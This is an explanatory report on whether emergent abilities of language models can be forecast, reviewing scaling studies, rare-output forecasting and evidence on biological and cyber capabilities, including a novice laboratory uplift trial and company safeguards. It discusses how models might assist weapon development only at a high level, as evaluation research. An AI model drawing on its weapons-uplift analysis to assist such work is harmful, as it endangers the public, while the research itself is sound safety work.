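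They also scored written answers with measures that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words and phrases. The ability still appeared suddenly, so they concluded that strict scoring did not fully explain the pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues later weakened that evidence with simulations showing that BLEU and a version of ROUGE can themselves change sharply after a small change in the error rate.

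The results on multiple-choice tasks are harder to dismiss. In smaller LaMDA models, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers changed together. At a certain scale they began to diverge, and accuracy rose. Anyone who tracked only the probability of the correct answer would have seen steady progress but no sign of when it would exceed the probabilities of the other answers.

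Some people took the Stanford result as a reason to worry less. Schaeffer suggested to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about large, unpredictable models with emergent abilities. He and his colleagues were more careful in the paper, writing that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages but that they were not claiming language models cannot have any. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

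Whether a skill arrives suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted when it would arrive. The experiments give good reason to doubt many claims of suddenness. They are much weaker evidence that the timing can be predicted, because Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after all the models existed. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores is better evidence, but it covered only problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally.

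### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why scores on such simple tests are so much less predictable than the loss.

They broke the scoring of a question into stages. The first quantity is the log-probability of the correct choice among everything the model could have written. The examiner converts this into an ordinary probability, then throws out everything that isn't one of the listed choices and rescales the rest to add up to one:

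p_choices(correct) = p(correct) / [p(choice 1) + p(choice 2) + …]

The model gets the point if the correct choice has the highest probability.

At each stage, the group checked how closely the result for each question followed training compute. On the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct choice was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% were above that level, and converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

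Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong choices. Suppose it gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. A developer could therefore forecast the 0.4 perfectly and still not know whether the model will get the question right.

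Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve this problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one, so the changes don't simply cancel out. The Brier score doesn't solve it either, because it also depends on the wrong options. It made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, but in some cases it tracked compute little better than accuracy did, so a smooth curve isn't necessarily easy to forecast.

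The 2024 group suggested forecasting the probability that a model assigns to each wrong option on each question. They found that larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The group left open whether such forecasts could be accurate.

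This matters for dangerous capabilities because many quick tests of biological knowledge are multiple-choice. A sudden rise on such a test may mean only that the model has begun to rank a correct answer above a plausible wrong one, even though its knowledge has been growing steadily.

### Abilities and levels of loss

A model's loss might be a better guide than compute to when a skill will appear. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss performed equally well on a variety of tasks, whether they were small and trained on more text or large and trained on less. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, which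 is evidence against the view that emergence is only a result of how tasks are scored.

If a developer knew the loss at which a skill appears, it could use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss. But it can find this threshold only from models that have already crossed it, so the threshold is unknown for a dangerous skill that no model has yet shown. Du and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict these abilities just by extrapolating from the performance of models with a higher loss.

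Even a small error in the threshold would matter, because the loss falls so slowly as compute increases. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, the compute needed is proportional to the loss raised to the power −20. If the skill requires a loss 5% lower than the developer believes, the model will need about 2.8 times as much compute. If the loss must be 10% lower, the model will need about eight times as much, or one and a half of Anthropic's original test intervals, each of which was a fourfold increase in compute.

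The result also holds only when the training text, the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens stay the same, as they did in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Companies usually change at least one of these between model generations, so they can't assume that the old threshold still applies.

### Luck in training

Most graphs of performance against scale show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that a second training run can give a very different result. Each run begins with a *random seed*, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the training data. The group trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their seeds.

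One task was adding long numbers. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. At many model sizes, most models either could do it or mostly failed, with few in between. As the models got larger, more of them succeeded. The researchers could make the ability seem to appear smoothly or suddenly by choosing which random seed to follow from one size to the next.

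Suppose every training run scores either 0% or 90%, and the share scoring 90% rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The average score climbs steadily from 18% to 72%. But the most common result is 0% at the first two sizes and 90% at the last two, so a developer who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous measure based on each model's worst token in an answer, and the groups remained. Each model really had either learned the general method or failed to. This challenges the idea that a better metric will always smooth out the jump.

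They also found that the ability first became possible at a fairly definite size. In the addition experiments, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the parts of the network that relate words to each other), though most runs succeeded only in considerably larger models. Single-layer models, however wide, were perfect at the lengths they had practiced but never learned to handle longer numbers. Wei and colleagues had suggested three years earlier that a task with many sequential steps might need a network with enough layers.

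To see whether the same thing happens with real language models, the group took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, erased its final attention layer and output layer, and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, some scored near zero while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored roughly 25% or higher. A model three times larger consistently reached roughly 25% with only 10% MMLU questions.

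This is weaker evidence about large models than the addition experiments are about small ones. The researchers erased and retrained part of an existing model instead of training 80 models from scratch, and much of the difference between the groups was in their ability to follow a multiple-choice format. Nobody has published a similar experiment on the largest models, because each repetition would cost as much as the original training run. Large models, which train on far more varied text, may learn most skills whatever the seed.

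If luck does play a part at that scale, a developer would have to estimate both the chance that a run acquires a skill and how good the model will be if it does. The chance that at least one model acquires the skill would also depend on how many companies are training models. Suppose ten companies each train one model of a certain size, and each run has an independent 10% chance of producing a dangerous skill. There is then a 65% chance that at least one model will have it, even though each company would be right to expect that its own will not.

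Later work has not settled how often jumps are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous measures of what happens inside a model, as the Stanford group had called for, and still found abrupt changes in small models. In 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommended checking whether a jump remains when the metric and the prompt are changed, and whether it comes from averaging easy and hard questions. It limited the strongest kind of emergence to cases where a large model uses a different internal mechanism from a small one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

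### When harm depends on getting everything right

Strict scoring may be right for a dangerous skill, because a person who follows instructions for making a weapon and gets 19 of 20 essential steps right may end up with nothing that works. Counting mistakes would show a model getting steadily better at helping, but the danger would still follow the pattern in the table of 20 steps, growing hardly at all for a long time and then quickly.

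Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute this. They wrote that the best metric depends on what people care about, and that they knew of no studies on whether human judgment has thresholds. Their argument suggests that measuring the individual steps could give earlier warning. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time needs only a modest improvement to complete the whole task fairly often, even if it has failed every complete attempt so far.

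Measuring the steps takes more work than choosing a different formula, because someone has to list them, know the right answer to each, and test several smaller models to see how fast the models are improving. This is easy for arithmetic but harder for biological weapons, where parts of the work are physical, several methods may succeed, and a step that seems minor on paper may be the one where most people fail. An outside tester who sees only the model's written answers also can't track the probability the model gave to the correct answer, though its developer can.

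How suddenly the danger rises also depends on who uses the model. Suppose an experienced biologist needs help with only five of the 20 steps and can reliably do the rest alone. If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, the biologist has a 33% chance of finishing, compared with 1% for a beginner who needs it for all 20. A model could therefore be dangerous in an expert's hands long before it is much use to a novice, and a test that uses only novices would not reveal this.

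Almost all the evidence for sudden gains comes from harmless skills such as arithmetic and word puzzles. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this about their own examples but warned that harmful abilities might emerge in the same way. Wei and colleagues made a similar point, while noting that some risks increase with scale without any sudden change. Only measurements of biological and cyber skills can show whether those skills have behaved like three-digit addition or like the smoother tasks in BIG-bench.

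## How far ahead a skill can be forecast

To forecast a skill, a developer needs a trend to extend, and small models that always fail at a task don't provide one. Researchers have instead looked for trends in success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect, in easier versions of the task, in a model's other skills, and in what happens inside a model during training. Their results can be compared by *reach*, the compute of the predicted model divided by the compute of the largest model used to predict it. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores had a reach of at least 1,000, but only for problems that much smaller models could occasionally solve.

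Forecasting is easiest once models do better than chance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy with an average error below three percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used to fit the curves. But the researchers fitted the curves only to runs that beat random guessing by at least five points, because lower scores were too noisy. Averages over many tasks are also predictable. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model's score on CORE, an aggregate of benchmarks, matched the predicted curve when it was extrapolated by a factor of eight.

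Some tasks improve steadily while others level off or get worse, so a formula may not be the best way to forecast accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to predict accuracy from the training records of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for a standard S-shaped curve.

### How many tasks follow a trend

Good forecasts on chosen tasks don't show what share of all tasks is predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether the score on each followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did for 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

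A trend found in one setup may also disappear in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, one group's models improved smoothly while another group's went up and down. The two setups differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Measuring the loss on different text could also change which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better models.

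The 39% figure depends on the data and techniques used. Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed data from only two projects, and they think better techniques might make more tasks predictable. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. But Lourie and colleagues advise developers to confirm that a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast, and nobody can do that for a skill that no model has yet shown.

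### Measuring success rates close to zero

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called PassUntil, in which each model keeps trying a problem until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt K, the estimated pass rate is 1/K. Testers can then distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts from one that solves it once in 10,000.

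Hu and colleagues expected pass rates to follow much the same relation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4:

−ln(pass rate) = c·N^−α

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants. Suppose the pass rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1% when a model doubles in size, so that the left side falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further doubling reduces it by another quarter, the next three pass rates will be about 0.6%, 2% and 5%. Someone who made only a hundred attempts per model would probably see no successes until the third or fourth size, while a tester using PassUntil would see a trend from the start.

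The group trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models to predict how the largest would perform. On the HumanEval programming problems, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% for one series, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That was the best of their four forecasts, and the worst, on a task of naming films from emoji, was about a fifth too high. The accuracy of the HumanEval forecast depended on fitting a separate curve to each problem and using the loss on the correct answers to fill in for the hardest problems. A single curve for the whole HumanEval set gave a prediction of 6.55%.

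Hu and colleagues forecast only a short way ahead. Their largest model took only about 2.6 times as much compute to train as the second-largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. They used 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size.

The relation also failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues examined eight that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of these, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula, so extending the early trend would have underestimated the improvement. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts. The group suggested that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that is weak in small models can become the main one in larger models. This explanation fits the curves, but the group proposed it after seeing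 them and did not look inside the models to test it.

Forecasts for tasks with many steps err in the opposite direction. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step holds it back. A developer who extends the early trend would then expect the skill too soon, which is better than expecting it too late when the skill is dangerous.

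### Making the task easier

Testers can give small models hints instead of waiting for rare successes. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), from Stanford University, describes this method, in which hints are information that a test-taker would not normally have. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, so the researchers could see a trend even where small models scored close to zero without hints.

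One forecast used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to estimate how a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within three points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error by only one point.

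A reach of 1,000 is far longer than anyone got with PassUntil. It comes from one series of models and one kind of problem, but the method also reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across GSM8K and two much harder benchmarks, with several other model families included. School mathematics is a favorable case because people already know the solutions and can easily reveal part of one. To write hints for a weapons task, testers would need a procedure they knew worked.

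Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, changed the model instead of the test. When they fine-tuned small models on a task, the models began to beat chance at a higher loss than they would have with only a few examples in the prompt. In other words, fine-tuning brought the skill forward to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data brought it forward further. The group fitted this formula to the results:

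E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the skill appears, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives an estimate of the loss at which the skill would appear without fine-tuning.

They tried this with OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which were still at chance, and checked the forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. The reach was 4.3 on MMLU and 3.9 on GSM8K, but only 2.3 on a grammar test called CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure may be too high, because a forecast based on checkpoints trained with somewhat more compute narrowly failed.

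Snell and colleagues used a fairly generous standard of success, accepting a forecast if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). In another experiment, they applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter model almost always failed. They predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats lower, which they translated into a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model. If 0.15 nats separates two models that differ more than fourfold in size, an error of 0.1 nats could span most of the interval between tests.

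Each forecast also applies to a particular training recipe. Two versions of OpenLLaMA differed only in their training text, yet the newer one began to do well on MMLU at a higher loss. The method correctly predicted which version would do well first, but Snell and colleagues had to fine-tune checkpoints of both to make the prediction. They don't know why fine-tuning has this effect, and they say it may help less on tasks that combine many skills. They also write that forecasting up to four times the training compute ahead is far short of what high-stakes decisions may need.

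### Predicting one skill from others

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a developer might forecast a skill from skills that are easier to measure. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models on eight common benchmarks. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% on its own, and the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. They then used two relations:

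S ≈ θ·log C + ν

score on a new task ≈ σ(β·S + α)

S is the three numbers, C is training compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The constants β and α depend on the task but not on the family, so Ruan and colleagues could put models from different companies on one curve.

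Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to 47 models, none trained with more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and tested them on 30 larger ones. Several tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words, turned out to follow a smooth curve. The curve was steep, but there were now enough models to trace it. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where the rise would come using models that did only slightly better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts held up.

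Ruan and colleagues also studied agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions. They accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from models that had scored much lower. But the calculation required GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody could have measured before GPT-4 existed. The result therefore shows that a developer can estimate a finished model's score on an expensive test from its results on cheap ones. This could help developers decide which dangerous-capability tests to run first, but it doesn't forecast when a skill will arrive.

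In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added dates to such forecasts. They tested six ways of predicting leading models' scores against past results from 38 models. Predicting a benchmark score directly from training compute gave a typical error of 11.9 percentage points. Predicting general ability from the release date, and then the score from general ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. For their actual forecasts, they measured general ability by Elo ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers, because these were available for almost every leading model. This gave a typical error of 9.5 points.

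The table gives their February 2025 estimates of when models would reach a high score on three agent benchmarks. The estimates for the first two assume the best publicly known tools and prompts.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | High score | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
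| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1, the level of human experts | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The interval for Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous skill, is three years wide. Pimpale and colleagues cite a growth rate at which the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months, so three years corresponds to a 16-fold range in compute. The interval for RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide. Their past checks are limited evidence of accuracy over such long periods, since some covered only two months.

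Elicitation added almost as much uncertainty as the trend did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the group's simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. With only simple tools, the expected date for reaching 90% would move from March 2026 to January 2028. The group also warned that progress might be faster than forecast, because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning models.

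### Watching for a precursor during training

A trend across models of different sizes can't show exactly when a skill will appear in a particular training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models. The runs at each size differed only in their random seeds, but they learned a simple repetition task at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

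In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a skill would appear in each individual training run. The models were tiny because Howe worked with a single consumer graphics card. The skill was *induction*, in which a model that sees a repeated sequence of tokens predicts what comes next by finding what came next the first time. Earlier research had shown that a simpler mechanism, the previous-token head, forms before induction does. This head is a part of the network that looks at the token immediately before the current one. Howe used its formation as an early warning of induction.

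Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. He counted the skill as present once repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests, which happened after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models learned the skill in almost the same order as their alarms went off (a rank correlation of 0.977). He could rank the runs equally well from their training loss, but only 50 steps ahead, when the skill was already emerging.

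To turn alarms into forecasts with a margin of error, he used half the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide. The interval contained the true time in all 15 remaining runs. He then fixed the rule and published it before training any new models. Its forecasts were right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

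To check for false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn the skill, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, too few for induction. The alarm did not go off in these models. He then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. He fixed this by requiring both a previous-token head and a slight improvement on repeated text. The combined rule raised no false alarms in these runs and gave a median of 1,900 steps of notice.

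Howe also looked for conditions in which the fixed interval would not hold, and found that halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the alarm and the skill. When he looked back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm had usually come about 84% of the way to the skill, however long that took. A new rule based on this proportion was right in all five runs of another blind test.

Howe's work is unusually careful, and he lists his failed predictions along with the successes, but the results are narrower than the title suggests. In the main group of runs, someone who knew the settings and always guessed the middle of the range would never have been wrong by more than about 13%. Howe had no false alarms in 33 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. He recorded his predictions in his own public code repository rather than with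 an independent registry.

Howe writes that he has not shown that the method works on frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Researchers knew which precursor of induction to look for, but most skills of concern have no known precursor. A company also trains a frontier model only once, so it has no group of similar runs for calibrating an alarm and no runs in which it deliberately blocked the skill. It would also have to recalibrate the alarm after any change to the training recipe that alters the timing. Howe suggests that companies could at least build a library of blocked runs.

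### Rare outputs after release

Sometimes a finished model already has a dangerous skill but shows it so rarely that testers miss it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly from Anthropic, tried to predict what a model would do over many more queries than they could test. For each query they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They then took the ten most dangerous queries in the sample and extrapolated how dangerous the worst query would be in a larger one:

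−ln(p) ≈ A·n^−b

Here p is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of n queries, and A and b are positive constants. This has the same form as the PassUntil formula, with the number of queries in place of model size.

The group generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, it predicted how likely the worst request among as many as 90,000 was to produce a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that allowed for different wordings, the group correctly predicted 75% of the time whether more than half of the answers to the worst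 request would contain harmful information.

A forecast that covers up to 900 times as many queries as the sample gives a developer no information about the next model. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future users would send the same kinds of queries as the sample contained, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. Their method is still the only one here that researchers have tried directly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information.

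### How much warning a developer gets

In multiples of training compute, the methods that can give notice before a model exists, or before its training ends, compare as follows.

| Source of the forecast | Skill | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Coding scores already above zero (OpenAI) | Writing short programs | at least 1,000 |
| Easier versions of the task (*Hinted Scaling Laws*) | School mathematics | 1,000 |
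| Accuracy already above chance (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*) | Standard benchmarks | up to 6.7 |
| Fine-tuned small models (Snell and colleagues) | Four standard benchmarks | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Very low pass rates (Hu and colleagues) | Writing short programs, two BIG-bench tasks | about 2.6 |
| A known precursor (Howe) | Induction | about 1.2 |

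If a skill can be forecast across a fourfold increase in compute, which was Anthropic's original test interval, a developer could find out at one test whether to expect the skill by the next. If it can be forecast across only a twofold increase, the skill could still appear between tests without warning. If compute grows eightfold a year, as Amodei said in 2023, a forecast across a fourfold increase covers eight months, and one across a thousandfold increase covers more than three years.

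The two longest forecasts were for tasks with answers that a computer can check, and researchers could get some successes on both from models a thousand times smaller. A developer forecasting when a model could help with a biological weapon might be able to do the same for individual parts of the work, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Fine-tuning is probably the most practical method, since developers already use it for elicitation, but it has been shown to forecast at most about one test interval ahead. Even with a forecast for each part, the developer would not know when a model could combine the parts well enough to help someone.

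## What happened with biological and cyber capabilities

The third step of Amodei's argument is that dangerous skills are as hard to foresee as other skills. Testers have now tracked two kinds of dangerous skill long enough to check this. In biology, the leading companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer show that their models were harmless, but nobody has established whether the models have become dangerous, or when. In cybersecurity, testers could measure the models' skill as it grew, and it grew faster than they had forecast.

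### The hurdles to a biological weapon

Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to know the biology, work out why experiments fail, do delicate work by hand, and get materials, equipment and a place to use them. A model may help greatly with one of these and not at all with another, so a good score on a test of one is weak evidence of its ability to help with the others.

Knowledge is the easiest to test, because a model only has to answer written questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave its questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models have since far surpassed the biology score and are quickly improving in chemistry.

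The best-known test of troubleshooting is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems from the nonprofit SecureBio. In 2025, three dozen leading experts took parts of it and averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Novices who used models to answer scored 28%, higher than the experts but only about half the latest models' scores. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the models. But a novice can also ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer, so a model's own score is a poor guide to how much it would help a novice.

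Researchers can also ask people to plan laboratory work and have experts judge the plans. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology procedure as those with only the internet. Carter Musheno, who describes the result in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, notes that it concerns writing the procedure, not carrying it out. An odds ratio can also make an effect sound larger than it is. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the group with the model had succeeded, not 47%.

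| What testers measure | How | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Written questions | Whether the model can apply it when an experiment fails |
| Troubleshooting | Questions about experiments that went wrong | Whether a novice would ask the right question |
| Planning | Written procedures, graded by experts | Whether anyone could carry them out |
| Hands-on skill | Novices working in a real laboratory | Whether they could get the materials and equipment |

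Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that most people will continue to fail at the physical work. Models help with early research and planning, but most of the difficult steps come later, and a plan fails if any step does. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is about 0.8%. Improving a few of them leaves the overall chance low, but can still increase it a lot. If a model raised three of the steps to 90%, the overall chance would be about 4.6%, almost six times as high. How much this increase matters depends on how many people try.

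According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them. Very few people have ever attempted such an attack, so there is little evidence of which barrier stops them.

### Virologists matched years ahead of the forecast

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity when models would reach various levels of skill. The institute also asked 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most participants did not expect models to match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so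 in April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' error of at least five years on such a precise question may support Amodei's third step less strongly than it appears to, because it may have more to do with what they knew about AI than with the skill itself. The institute concluded that they were underestimating what existing models could do. A developer with test scores from several generations of models would have started with much better information. Nobody has published a forecast made in advance from such scores, so the survey doesn't settle whether a better-informed forecaster would have predicted the result.

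The institute also asked experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. Taken literally, o3's result should have raised their estimate fivefold. But the experts may have been imagining a model of the 2030s, with many abilities besides answering virology questions. A model that reached the same score in 2025 without those abilities would be less dangerous.

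### Safeguards without proof of danger

Companies had to make decisions on incomplete evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of required protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the ASL-3 rules for models in public use are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. To meet these rules, the company built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

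OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk. Google also strengthened its precautions that year. Hindustan Times reported that the three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

These dates mark when the companies lost confidence that their models were harmless. A model may have become able to give dangerous help earlier, without anyone noticing, or may not be able to yet. The dates therefore do not show that a forecast of "mid-2025" for the dangerous skill was right.

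Acting this early had drawbacks, since the safeguards took work to build and a classifier will sometimes block legitimate research. Anthropic judged the burden on its operations reasonable, but expects that safeguards for more capable models may be more burdensome, which would make it harder to justify acting on suspicion alone.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct public evidence on hands-on work. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no models.

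For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks resembling parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave no procedures or technical help, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological advice. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

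The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the group with models did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

The interval is so wide because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and 73% for one that tripled them. Their failure to find a significant difference is good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

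Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models.

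The researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is more sensitive than the main comparison but less convincing, because they chose it after seeing the results. The interval leaves open the possibility that access to AI made no difference or slightly reduced the chance of success.

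One of the models available throughout the trial was o3, which had matched the top virologists on written questions. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had stated that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. In the trial, however, o3 did not noticeably help novices complete the laboratory work.

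How long that will last depends on why the novices failed. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a later analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found that they frequently gave wrong advice. Better models could remove that obstacle quickly, but they might not help much if the trouble was a lack of manual skill. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

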